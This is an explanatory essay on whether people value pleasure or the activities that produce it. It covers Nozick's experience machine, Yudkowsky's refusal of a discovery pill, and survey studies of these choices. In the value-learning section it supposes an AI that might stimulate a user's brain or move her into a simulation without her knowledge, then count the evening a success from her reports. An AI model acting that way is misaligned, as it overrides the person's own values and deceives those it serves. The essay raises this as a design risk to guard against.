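# Do people value pleasure or the activities that give it? Games, science and the modelling of human preferences

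## Four things a player or a scientist might care about

People spend whole evenings on video games and whole careers on science, and most of them enjoy it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people ultimately want only enjoyment or also value activities like playing and investigating for their own sake. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since added evidence. The dispute now also has practical importance because some researchers want to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work out what people value, partly from how they behave, and then act on it.

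A woman is three hours into a hard puzzle game and has been stuck on one level since dinner. She could look up the solution in ten seconds, but she hasn't. A biologist is running an experiment for the fourth time to find out whether a protein does what he thinks it does. Both would probably say they keep going because they enjoy it. That may well be true, but we still wouldn't know what they would be sorry to lose.

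The player and the biologist might care about the pleasure, both the jolt when the last piece fits and the quieter contentment of being absorbed. On this *pleasure view*, they care for its own sake only about how the activity feels, and any other source of the same feeling would do as well. They might instead care about the whole experience, which also includes seeing the level, being stuck, having the idea and watching it work. On this *experience view*, it makes no difference to them whether any of it is real. On the *activity view*, the player wants to actually work the puzzle out, and the biologist wants to actually investigate the protein. On the *result view*, they care about the outcome, a finished level or knowledge of what the protein does, however it comes about. If this view is true of the biologist, he loses nothing he cares about if a rival laboratory publishes the answer first.

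The four usually occur together, so separating them takes some unusual offers. The table shows what a person would choose if they cared about only one of the four. In the first three columns, the choice is between the offer and carrying on as usual. In the last column, it is between joyless work and a mildly pleasant evening off.

| | A pill with more pleasure than the activity gives, and nothing else | A simulation they could never detect, just as pleasant | The result, delivered without the work | The real activity with the joy gone |
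|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure view | Takes the pill | Indifferent | Declines, unless the gift feels better than the work | Takes the evening off |
| Experience view | Declines | Indifferent | Declines | Depends on whether the joy was part of the experience they wanted |
| Activity view | Declines | Declines | Declines | Carries on |
| Result view | Declines | Declines | Accepts | Carries on, if there is no easier way to the result |

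If the player does the reasoning for a crossword in a simulation, she has really solved it. A simulation that tests the activity view therefore has to make her feel that she worked out the answers when she didn't. The biologist's case is simpler, because he learns nothing about the real protein by studying a made-up one.

Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, an imagined device that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank, is the best-known version of this test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, Nozick gave several reasons for staying out of it. One was that people want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them, which is the activity view. Another was that they want to make a difference in the world, which sounds closer to the result view. So refusing to plug in does not by itself show which of the two views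 a person holds. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, notes that many people take the example to refute every theory on which well-being depends only on mental states, though she thinks its implications are more complicated.

Most people probably care about more than one of these things. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) says that he would refuse a pill that gave him the joy of discovery, and that he wants real complications in his life, not just the feeling of them. He would also stay out of a simulated world, even if he could take a pill to forget that it was simulated. But he does not value activity alone. He sees no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever look, and he thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and somebody takes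 joy in it. Someone who would refuse the simulation but still be sorry to lose the joy fits no single row of the table.

### Ends and means

Each of the four views is a claim about a *terminal value*, something a person cares about for its own sake. An *instrumental value* is something a person cares about only for what it leads to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* gives the example of money, which would be worthless if no one ever sold anything.

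A person can value the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* observes that someone may want to own a dog and may also want the dog because they want a companion. Yudkowsky gives the example of taking an ibuprofen for a headache that comes on while he is writing. He values being rid of the pain for its own sake and can also value it as a means. Similarly, the player's enjoyment may be worth having and also keep her at the level long enough to solve it. Proving that she values the pleasure for its own sake therefore wouldn't rule out her valuing other things that way too. Yudkowsky argues that all value comes down to happiness only if happiness is the only consequence that counts in any decision, and that it isn't enough for happiness to be present in most decisions, or even to be the most important consequence in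 all of them.

Everyday words blur these distinctions. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives "fun" as an example of a terminal goal. Fun could mean the feeling or the playing, so a person who sincerely calls it one of their terminal goals has not yet chosen between the pleasure view and the activity view.

A little decision theory makes the distinction sharper. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for the outcomes a person cares about more. Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), combines it with a second function, which gives the probability of each outcome *o* if the person takes action *a*. The expected utility of the action is then

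EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*,

and an ideal decision-maker takes the action for which this sum is highest. In his example someone's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. With penicillin she survives with probability 0.9, without it 0.3, so the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3 and the sibling gives her the penicillin. Penicillin appears nowhere in U. All its value comes from the probabilities, and if the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, that value would vanish while U stayed exactly as it was.

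On the pleasure view, the puzzle game is a means, like the penicillin. The player wants it because she expects it to feel good, and she would drop it for anything that felt better. On the activity view, playing is itself part of U.

Tilley (2012), in *Hedonism*, explains that utility in economics is a measure of preference, so one thing has more utility than another if the person prefers it. Even if everyone maximises utility, it doesn't follow that everyone is ultimately after a feeling. Yudkowsky makes a related point about a mother who cares for her son. If her utility function covered only her own states of mind, she would be indifferent between a future in which he is well and one in which she falsely believes he is, provided that her state of mind was the same in both. The second future corresponds to the simulation column of the table.

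Real people may not fit this scheme neatly. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek caution in *Terminal Value*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, that nobody knows how far the concept applies to living things. Yudkowsky thinks people do not know their own terminal values and can recover them only by error-prone detective work.

### What moves people and what is good for them

*Psychological hedonism* is the claim that people ultimately desire only pleasure and the absence of pain. *Hedonism about well-being* is the claim that only pleasure is good for a person, and only pain or displeasure is bad for them. In *Hedonism*, Gregory (2015) treats these as different issues, since people may not always do what is good for them.

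Psychological hedonism and hedonism about well-being could each be true without the other. Suppose psychological hedonism is true, and the biologist has run every experiment for the pleasure it gives him. Understanding the protein might still be good for him apart from that pleasure, and he would then be getting a benefit he never ultimately wanted. Now suppose that only pleasure is good for anyone, and that he spends ten joyless years on the protein because he wants to understand it. Psychological hedonism is then false of him. A hedonist about well-being can accept that, and will add that he has made his own life worse. The hedonist doesn't have to advise him to aim at pleasure, because, as Tilley points out, people may bring more pleasure into the world when they forget about it and strive for knowledge or friendship.

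Psychological hedonism is also harder to refute than it looks. In 1729 Joseph Butler objected that people desire esteem and knowledge, which are not pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply, which relies on the idea of a *basic* desire, one that a person has independently of any thought about what its object will bring. The hedonist grants that a biologist wants knowledge, but says the biologist wants it only because he expects it to please him, so the desire is not basic. The hedonist can explain any choice this way, whether someone goes to wrestling practice that will hurt their knees or stays at home with a plate of linguine. Because the claim fits every possible choice, no choice can count as evidence for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports very little support today for the strong version, on which desires for pleasure and against pain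 govern all behaviour, but calls the weak version, on which they have some influence, uncontroversially true.

Psychological hedonism claims that pleasure is behind every motive a person has, so a single soldier who dies for her comrades with no thought of pleasure is enough to refute it. But that would not show that people play puzzle games for something other than pleasure. Pleasure might explain why a player solves puzzles but not why she loves her children or why a biologist does research, so each activity needs its own evidence.

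The experience view also resembles a theory of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes philosophers who hold that valuable consciousness is what matters, and that consciousness can be valuable for reasons other than pleasure.

### What an AI would do with the answer

*Value learning* is the project of building an AI that infers what people value from their choices, words or reactions, and then acts on it. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin asks which kind of valuing such a system should learn, because people value things in several ways. For example, the biologist chooses to stay late and says that he wants the truth. His brain has learned to assign a high value to certain actions and outcomes, and he is disposed to take pleasure in a clean result. An AI could learn from any of these, but it might reach different conclusions about what he values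 depending on which it used.

A *reward function* specifies how much reward a learning system gets from each state or event. Butlin explains that, in standard theory, it both defines the best behaviour, as whatever earns the most reward, and describes the feedback from which the system learns. He suggests that people have something similar, an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad when they learn what to value. Food and injury count from the start, but people have to learn to value books and sports. A utility function, by contrast, ranks outcomes and need not describe any feedback.

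*Wireheading* means producing the reward signal or the pleasure directly, without what normally causes it. The name comes from the idea of running a wire into the brain. The pill in the table is a mild case.

Suppose an AI has watched the player for a year and wants to help her. If it can only recommend games, it hardly matters which of the four views it has inferred, since a good puzzle game scores well on all of them. A more capable system would act differently depending on the view. Under the pleasure view, it would look for a drug or a way to stimulate her brain. Under the experience view, a flawless simulation would be enough. Under the activity view, it would find her harder puzzles and hide the solutions from her, and under the result view, it would finish the level for her while she sleeps.

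A small difference in the weight an AI gives to pleasure can change what it does, as some invented numbers show. Let *p* be the pleasure in an outcome and *a* the amount of real activity, and let the AI's estimate of her utility be *wp* + (1 − *w*)*a*, where *w* is the weight it gives to pleasure. An evening of play has *p* = 1 and *a* = 1, so its utility is 1 whatever the weight. Direct stimulation has *p* = 10 and *a* = 0, so its utility is 10*w*. The AI therefore leaves her to her game if *w* = 0.08, when stimulation scores 0.8, but chooses stimulation if *w* = 0.12, when it scores 1.2. It may be unable to tell 0.08 from 0.12 from her ordinary evenings, because pleasure and activity rise and fall together in them. The formula also assumes that pleasure and activity add. If they multiply, as Yudkowsky's remark about genuine discovery and joy would suggest, stimulation scores zero however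 strong it is.

Butlin proposes as a rule of thumb that designers should be wary of any target that would give a high score to a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation. A hedonist about well-being will reject the rule, because on that theory a player whose brain is stimulated may be doing very well. But that theory is about what is good for the player. If she values solving puzzles, an AI that stimulates her brain instead has failed to act on her values, even if it has benefited her.

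She might also never object. Yudkowsky worries about agents powerful enough to move people into a simulated world without their knowledge, and says this would disturb him even if they never found out. A player moved this way would keep reporting that she was enjoying her game, so an AI that judged its success by her reports would count the evening as a success.

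## The argument from a pill that gives the joy of discovery

Yudkowsky first refused the pill in a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, some years before he wrote about it in 2007. Stock had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real joy. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible, but that he wouldn't voluntarily take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much better that the real thing couldn't compete, and that Yudkowsky would have more fun taking them than doing the scientific work. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. As he tells it in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Stock seemed genuinely surprised, which surprised Yudkowsky.

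The two men agreed about how the pill might feel. Stock thought that settled the matter. Yudkowsky granted the point and still didn't want the pill, which is hard to explain if joy was all he wanted from science. In steps, the argument is:

1. Someone who ultimately wants only his own pleasure will choose whatever he believes will give him the most of it.
2. Yudkowsky accepts that the pill may give him more pleasure than real research.
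3. He would refuse it anyway.
4. He does not refuse because he expects the pill to cost him pleasure in some other way.
5. So he ultimately wants something besides his own pleasure.

This conclusion doesn't yet show that Yudkowsky values discovery itself. He might refuse the pill because his work would help other people. Toby, a commenter on the essay, raises this reason and then sets it aside. Yudkowsky might also want a reputation, which a pill wouldn't give him. To show that he values discovery itself, we have to suppose that he would still refuse the pill if nobody else would benefit from his work or hear of it.

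Another commenter doubts that the pill could work. He thinks it might give him the joy of achievement for a while, but that he would then look for the achievement and find nothing. A third mentions drugs that give people a sense of major discovery, which disappears when the drug wears off. A pill that avoided this problem would have to make its user believe he had discovered something, which would make it close to an experience machine.

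### How much the refusal has to prove

Yudkowsky's standard of proof requires happiness to be the only consequence that counts. He took it from the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, though he couldn't remember which paper it came from. Sober and Wilson (2000), in *Résumé de « Unto Others [Vers les autres] »*, define wanting something solely as a means. A person wants *m* solely as a means to *e* if she wants both, and wants *m* only because she believes that getting it will help her get *e*. If she wants something for reasons beyond such usefulness, her desire is *ultimate* and the thing she wants is a terminal value.

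On this definition, if nine tenths of the biologist's wish to understand the protein comes from the pleasure he expects, and the other tenth is simply a wish to understand it, he does not want the knowledge solely as a means to pleasure.

But a remaining tenth wouldn't be enough to make him refuse Stock's pill. Suppose that the values of pleasure and real discovery add up, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and that an ordinary day of research has one unit of each. The day is then worth 1, and a pill with twice the pleasure and no discovery is worth 1.8. So if Yudkowsky would turn down a pill that gave more pleasure than science could, he probably cares a good deal about something other than pleasure.

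The pill gives the joy of discovery without a discovery, whereas his unseen screensaver produces pictures with nobody there to see them. He argues from these two cases that a discovery must be both real and enjoyed to have its full value. Nozick (1989) takes a similar position in *The examined life*, where he says that people would not plug into an experience machine but would not plug into an anaesthetising machine either.

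However, the screensaver doesn't quite support the part about joy. Nobody is in the room, so the example suggests that art needs an audience, and an audience can look at a picture without enjoying it. A better test would be a biologist who finds out what the protein does and feels nothing. Many people would probably say he has still achieved something worth having, though it would be worth more if he had enjoyed it.

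### Nozick's machine

Refusing the pill is compatible with the experience view, since the pill gives only the joy of research and not the rest of the experience. The experience machine gives the whole experience. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks she is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. Inside, she believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so she needn't stay out to look after them. These details remove ordinary reasons for refusing, such as a poor choice of experiences or a duty to others.

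Nozick thinks we still wouldn't plug in, and gives three reasons. We want to do certain things, and sometimes want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine limits us to a reality that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper. This last reason fits the biologist much better than the player, because people also made her puzzle game. If the player objects to the machine, it is more likely because she wouldn't really be solving anything.

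Nozick then imagines further machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A *transformation machine* would turn us into whatever sort of person we want to be. A *result machine* would produce any result in the world that we would have produced ourselves. If people cared only about experiences, character and results, the three machines together should satisfy them. Nozick finds it most disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us, and suggests that we may want to live our own lives, in contact with reality.

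This is close to the activity view, and Yudkowsky says something similar about freedom. He cares whether people reached their situation by their own efforts, and he could value an otherwise identical outcome differently if an outside puppet master were involved. But Nozick doesn't argue the case of the result machine at length, and reactions to it probably depend on the result. A biologist looking for a cure for his daughter's illness would switch it on at once, while one who is curious about a protein might not.

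In *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), Fred Feldman suggests that Nozick's four paragraphs on the experience machine may work like a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in them. Some take the machine to show that people want things besides experiences, while others take it to show that things besides experiences are good for people. Nozick went beyond the claim about wants in 1989, when he wrote that a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important.

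The argument about motives requires only that people want the connection. But a refusal is good evidence that they do only if nothing irrelevant causes it. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, reports that status quo bias, a preference for how things already are, distorts people's judgements about the scenario.

The two offers also differ in how long they last. In 1989 Nozick asked about plugging in for the rest of one's life, and he was careful not to say that nobody should ever use the machine for a while. Someone could take the pill for an evening and still refuse to give up research for it.

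### Butler's stone

Nozick's remark that we sometimes want an experience only because we first want to do the thing resembles a much older argument by Butler. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, Butler distinguishes self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires for outside things such as food, honour or the good of a neighbour. He argues that the pleasure we get from these things depends on our wanting them. Eating would give us no more pleasure than swallowing a stone if we had no appetite for food. So the desire comes before the pleasure, and it is a desire for the food.

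The biologist's joy at a clean result seems to fit this description. A visitor to the laboratory who didn't care what the protein does could look at the same result and feel nothing. But Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, points out that we can enjoy a cool breeze or a colourful sunset without having wanted it, and therefore limits Butler's premise to some outside things.

Sober and Wilson are not hedonists, but they think the argument fails. Sober's objection, as Tilley reconstructs it, is that pleasure and the expectation of pleasure are different things. Suppose a friend tells the player that a certain puzzle is fun. She expects to enjoy it, so she starts to want to solve it. When she solves it, she is pleased, and Butler is right that her pleasure came after her desire and because of it. But she wanted to solve the puzzle only because she expected to enjoy it, so her desire was instrumental.

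The Scottish jurist Lord Kames tried to close this gap in the eighteenth century. He argued that if an act pleases us only when we want to do it, we can't expect pleasure from it until we want to do it. Tilley replies that we can expect pleasure on other grounds, such as a trusted person's word or the act's likeness to things that have pleased us before. He also considers a weaker version, on which a person has no *strong* evidence of coming pleasure until she has the desire. This version fails too, because if a new puzzle resembles many that the player has enjoyed, and nothing suggests that this one will be different, she has strong evidence before she wants to solve it.

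Perhaps Butler was arguing against a cruder theory, on which every desire *is* a desire for pleasure. On this theory, a person who says she wants a new watch really wants the pleasure she connects with owning one. Tilley thinks the argument has only limited success here as well. The theory's defenders will read "a desire for food" as "a desire for the pleasure of food", and Butler's premise then no longer implies that anyone wants the food itself. The argument may persuade people who are undecided, but it assumes that people want things other than pleasure, which these hedonists deny.

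Tilley does find a use for Butler's premise, against the common inference that because we normally get pleasure when we fulfil a desire, pleasure was most likely what we wanted. If Butler is right, fulfilling a desire often produces the pleasure, whatever gave rise to the desire. The player would then be pleased to solve the level whether she had wanted to solve it for its own sake or for the fun, so we can't infer her motive from the fact that she is always pleased when she succeeds. Tilley does not defend the premise, but he finds that a great many philosophers accept it.

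Unlike Butler's argument, the pill case can answer Sober's objection, which depends on the possibility that the player wants the solution only for the pleasure she expects. If so, she should lose interest in the solution once she has an easier way to get the same pleasure, just as the sibling in Yudkowsky's example would lose interest in penicillin after finding a better drug. If she still wants to solve the puzzle when she could take the pill instead, her desire does not depend only on the pleasure.

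### Does the thought of the pill put people off?

A hedonist can answer that Yudkowsky refuses the pill because the thought of it is unpleasant to him now. A commenter on his essay explains his own refusal in roughly this way. He writes that he normally wouldn't take the pill because he seems to be built to enjoy feeling that his state of mind comes largely from his own thoughts and not from chemicals.

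Nozick had dismissed this kind of answer in advance, asking what a few moments of distress are compared with a lifetime of bliss. His reply works against a hedonist who believes that people seek the most pleasure over their whole lives, but not against one who believes that people choose whichever option is more pleasant to think about at the moment of choice. On the second theory, later bliss attracts people only through how pleasant it is to think about now, so a strong enough distaste would keep them from choosing it.

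The thought may be unpleasant for the reason Nozick gave in 1989, which is that people want their achievements to be real and take pleasure in them because they think they are. Yudkowsky's distaste would then come from caring about real discovery, but it could also be plain squeamishness, like a fear of needles. To find out which, one could first offer him a harmless treatment that removes the distaste. He should welcome the treatment if he is only squeamish, but refuse it if he cares about real discovery, because it would lead him to give that up. If the commenter wants only the *feeling* that his mind runs on its own thoughts, a better pill could include that feeling.

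The hedonist could say that the thought of the treatment is unpleasant too, and could say the same about every further offer. But unless there is a separate way to measure the distaste, the theory then fits every choice, which is a familiar problem. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that the most natural reading of psychological hedonism is as a claim of empirical psychology, and it must be possible for evidence to count against an empirical claim. Stock seems to have assumed that people try to get the most pleasure over their lives. Even if the present-distaste theory is true, people who refuse the pill because of distaste are not doing that.

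### Is it arbitrary to stop at science?

A commenter objects that Yudkowsky simply stops asking for reasons wherever he likes. Yudkowsky says he values science for its own sake, but other people don't value it, so the commenter asks why he does and concludes that it must make him happy.

Every chain of reasons has to end somewhere, and the hedonist's ends at pleasure. But if wanting science always needs a further reason, so does wanting pleasure. In *Bishop Butler's Refutation of Psychological Hedonism* (1943), R. Jackson notes that someone who asks "Why do you desire this?" may mean "What else do you desire that this would help you get?" Jackson calls that question improper because, strictly speaking, we desire only what we are ultimately after and merely pursue the means to it.

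The commenter's question could also be about causes. Something surely explains why Yudkowsky cares about science and his neighbour doesn't, perhaps their genes or schooling, and pleasure may well be part of it. A boy who enjoyed his first chemistry set may grow up to care about chemistry, but he need not now be pursuing the pleasure that first made him care. The pill gives us a reason to stop looking for further reasons at one point rather than another, because it lets us take away the supposed further reason and see whether the desire goes too.

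The same commenter proposes calling the final reason for any action "happiness" by convention, much as people write "QED" at the end of a proof. Another replies that love, the pursuit of knowledge and watching a scary film are rather different experiences, and that if everything is about happiness, the word means nothing. The convention wouldn't help Stock either, because if "happiness" means whatever a person ultimately wants, and Yudkowsky ultimately wants real discoveries, the pill can't give him happiness.

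### Could the refuser be wrong about his own good?

Toby thinks Yudkowsky could coherently fight to avoid the pill while believing his life would go better if somebody slipped it into his drink. Toby objects that Yudkowsky asks whether we *should* care about things apart from the happiness they bring but shows only that he *does*.

This is a fair criticism. Toby is himself a hedonist about well-being. He says that when we ask whether we would still want something if it didn't make us happy, the answer is often no, and that people who disagree may not have fully imagined the case without any happiness. He also thinks that a life can't go better because of something that never affects the person's mental states. Finally, he thinks that preference-based theories count too many preferences, including those based on false beliefs, like wanting a Ferrari because one thinks it is safer.

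Nozick would ask Toby to consider our children. We wouldn't wish them a very satisfying life if their friends secretly laughed at their work and their partners were unfaithful, even if they never found out. Most people probably share that reaction, but it won't persuade someone who has already decided that undetected deception does no harm.

None of this answers the objection to psychological hedonism, as Toby agrees. Saying that Yudkowsky is wrong to refuse the pill means accepting that he wants something besides his own pleasure.

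It would damage the argument more if Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted his own behaviour. He was predicting what he would do about a pill that did not exist, and people can be wrong about such things. He might take it on a bad day in the laboratory. But if he then wanted to keep taking it, that wouldn't show what he had wanted beforehand, because the pill might have changed what he wanted.

### Pleasure with an object

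The argument so far assumes that pleasure is a feeling a pill could give on its own. Goldman (2016), in *Pleasure (and Happiness and Good Lives)*, distinguishes three kinds of pleasure: sensory pleasure, such as that of a massage; pleasure *in* something, such as a round of golf or a new car; and the warm glow people feel when they learn of an award or accomplishment. Feldman bases his hedonism on the second kind, which he calls *attitudinal* pleasure. On his account, a person can be pleased *that* something is the case, much as she might believe or hope that it is, without having any particular sensation.

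If this is the pleasure that matters, Stock's pill may not provide it. The biologist is pleased he has found out what the protein does. A drug that gives him a warm glow does not make him pleased about that unless it also makes him believe he has found it out. So a hedonist who values this kind of pleasure can turn down a pill that gives only the glow and still be a hedonist.

The experience machine is harder for Feldman, because it does supply the belief, and a person can be pleased about something false. He has therefore considered a version of hedonism on which pleasure counts for more when its object is real. This is very close to Yudkowsky's conclusion. On both views, joy in a genuine discovery is worth more than joy in a fake one, and a discovery that pleases nobody lacks full value.

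The remaining disagreement is whether the good thing is the pleasure or the discovery. In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) holds that if someone takes pleasure in something, the *object* of the pleasure is good for that person. The biologist's pleasure then explains why the finding is good for him, but the good thing is the finding. In the machine there would be no finding, so presumably nothing of that kind would benefit him.

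These are theories of what is good for people, but attitudinal pleasure is also relevant to their motives. When the player says that she plays because she enjoys it, she may mean that she wants a certain feeling, in which case other sources of that feeling would satisfy her. She may instead mean that she enjoys *solving puzzles*, in which case pleasure that isn't about solving puzzles wouldn't count. Her sentence is true on either reading, but Stock's pill would be an obvious improvement only on the first.

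### The paradox of hedonism

People who aim directly at pleasure often get less of it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called this the *paradox of hedonism*. Butler had already described it, writing that "disengagement is absolutely necessary to enjoyment" and that someone fixed on his own interest may miss pleasures that are open to others. John Stuart Mill wrote more bluntly, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." Similarly, the player probably won't have much fun if she stops every two minutes to check whether she is having any.

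The paradox suggests that a person who wants a lot of pleasure from puzzles or science has to care about something other than pleasure, at least while doing them. This is evidence against the idea that people always consciously aim at pleasure.

The paradox of hedonism doesn't show that pleasure isn't people's ultimate aim. A hedonist can throw herself into a puzzle because she knows that this is how to enjoy it, just as someone who wants to fall asleep knows not to try too hard. It also doesn't show that anything besides pleasure is good for people. In *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism* (2021), Alexander Dietz observes that the paradox is a psychological claim, so it isn't obvious how it could be an objection to hedonism about welfare.

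The paradox also depends on how people get their pleasure. One of Yudkowsky's commenters notes that the paradox presumably wouldn't apply to a pleasure machine, which works whether or not its user cares about anything else. Someone who had learned to care about puzzles only to enjoy herself would no longer need to care about them once she had the pill. If she still cared, she would now want to solve puzzles for their own sake, whatever her original reasons.

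### One refuser and everyone else

If Yudkowsky really would refuse the pill, understands what it does, and isn't refusing out of squeamishness or attachment to his present life, then he has at least one terminal value besides his own pleasure. That is enough to refute psychological hedonism. He says he would also refuse a simulated world, which counts against the experience view. We still don't know whether he cares more about doing the research or having the knowledge. We also have only his word for all this. When Luke Muehlhauser returned to the question in 2011, he looked to neuroscience for evidence.

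The argument doesn't establish what Stock wants. He seems to have thought that more fun was a sufficient reason to take the pills, and he may have been right about himself. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether people would think less of him if he admitted that he found being a wirehead very appealing. If he meant it, his preference and Yudkowsky's don't contradict each other, because each was describing only his own values.

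Yudkowsky says he doesn't value ice cream as an end in itself, apart from anyone eating it. He could therefore accept a pill that gives the pleasure of ice cream and still refuse the one that gives the joy of scientific discovery, so his refusal doesn't settle what he wants from everything else he enjoys.

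## What people choose when pleasure and reality are separated

Yudkowsky spoke only for himself when he refused the pill, and Nozick expected most people to share his reaction to the machine. Since 2010, philosophers have asked students, online workers and other philosophers about versions of the experience machine. Most people refuse it when the question follows Nozick's wording. In other versions, between about a tenth and nearly nine tenths of people choose the machine.

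Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 experience machine scenario to first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who preferred reality gave reasons that the scenario ruled out, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. Philosophers call this *imaginative resistance*. Some students mentioned responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had told readers to ignore, and 9% of those who preferred reality said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". These students may have been rejecting a worse machine than the one Nozick described.

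Imaginative resistance can't easily explain the whole result. If we leave out the 34%, about 44 refusers remain against 13 who accepted. Even if all of the 34% would have accepted a machine they trusted, a small majority of the class would still have refused. The majority disappears only if we also discount the 10% of refusers whom Weijers thought had imagined too much, for example because they found the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia points out that this is a little unfair, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's reasons for staying out.

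### People who are already inside

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked whether people would leave an experience machine, rather than whether they would enter one. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he asked 72 undergraduates to imagine that a stranger comes to the door on a Saturday morning and explains that their brains have been plugged into one by mistake, and that their whole lives so far have been a computer program. The students then had to say whether they would like to leave.

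The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% of students chose to leave when they were told nothing about their real lives. The share was 13% when the real life was in a maximum-security prison and 50% when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Each version had only 24 respondents, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student.

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes the same bias in more ordinary choices. In one study, experimenters randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10% accepted an offer to swap. In another, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable, expensive power preferred what they had, as did 58% of those with cheaper, less reliable power. Only 6% of each group preferred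 the other group's combination. A common explanation is that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain.

De Brigard's question is a form of *reversal test*. People who refuse to enter the machine because they value reality should also want to leave it, while people who just dislike change should stay wherever they are. His results are mixed. About half the students chose to leave for a real life they knew nothing about, which people who cared only about pleasure and familiarity would have had little reason to do. Those students may have valued reality, but they may also have been curious or supposed that their real families were waiting outside.

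De Brigard's version also has the opposite fault to Nozick's. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the machine is now the status quo, so the bias favours it. In another of De Brigard's versions, students learned that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. The philosopher Basil Smith put a similar question to a more varied sample from two countries, and 71% chose to stay. Weijers thinks most of the difference may be due to Smith's greater emphasis on having to start a new life.

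Smith doubts that wanting to stay in the machine is always a bias. Anyone who leaves loses friends, a home and unfinished projects, and it is reasonable to mind losing them. A biologist who discovered that his protein was part of a program might see no point in studying it any more but still want to go back to his colleagues.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to keep familiarity from favouring either option. In his version a stranger, Boris, learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Respondents judged which would be best for Boris himself, assuming that the machine works perfectly and ignoring any effects on his family or society.

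This wording deals with status quo bias, malfunction, duties to others and the exits every two years, at least for respondents who follow the instructions. Of roughly 80 students, 54.5% chose the machine for Boris, compared with 16% who would have entered Nozick's machine themselves. With a sample this small, the true percentage could easily be between the low forties and the mid-sixties, so it is safer to say that opinion was divided than that a majority favoured the machine.

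Status quo bias probably explains some of the change, but less than a third of it on the figures in *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018). Weijers divides a difference of about 40 percentage points into 16 from removing irrelevant details, 12 from choosing for a stranger and 12 from neutralising the status quo. An earlier round of the experiment shows the same 12-point effect. 75 of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when he had lived half his life in one, compared with 45 of 93 when he had not. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the expected direction about one time in twenty.

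The 12 points from choosing for a stranger are harder to interpret. If people think more clearly about strangers, their advice to Boris may be the better guide. But the question about Boris is what would be *best for him*, and a person can care about doing real research and still think a stranger would be better off with more pleasure. A person's own refusal may therefore be better evidence of what they value than their advice.

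Rowland noticed another problem with Weijers's scenario, which made the machine far more enjoyable than reality. A respondent could value reality and still recommend the machine for the extra pleasure. Rowland therefore gave 81 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. This time 73 (90%) chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

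These results are consistent with people placing a limited value on reality. Suppose a respondent thinks reality is worth *r* units of pleasure to Boris, and the machine gives him *g* more units than reality does. The respondent will choose reality if *r* is greater than *g*. In Rowland's version *g* is zero, so anyone who gives reality any value should choose it. In Weijers's version *g* is large, and a little under half still chose reality. Answers to De Brigard's prison and Monaco scenarios show the same sensitivity to pleasure.

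But in Rowland's version people lose no pleasure by choosing reality, and critics think this makes the choice too easy. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, calls this the *freebie problem*. Even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality when the pleasure is equal, because there is a 1% chance that reality adds something. The survey also didn't offer the answer "it makes no difference", which a convinced hedonist would want to give.

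Rowland has a fair reply to the complaint that the survey had no box for "equally good". People who thought the lives equally good should have split about evenly between the two boxes, but the answers were not evenly split. Only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, while most explained that reality matters in itself, which a person who was hedging would probably not write. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that most of these respondents gave reality some value, though it can't show how much.

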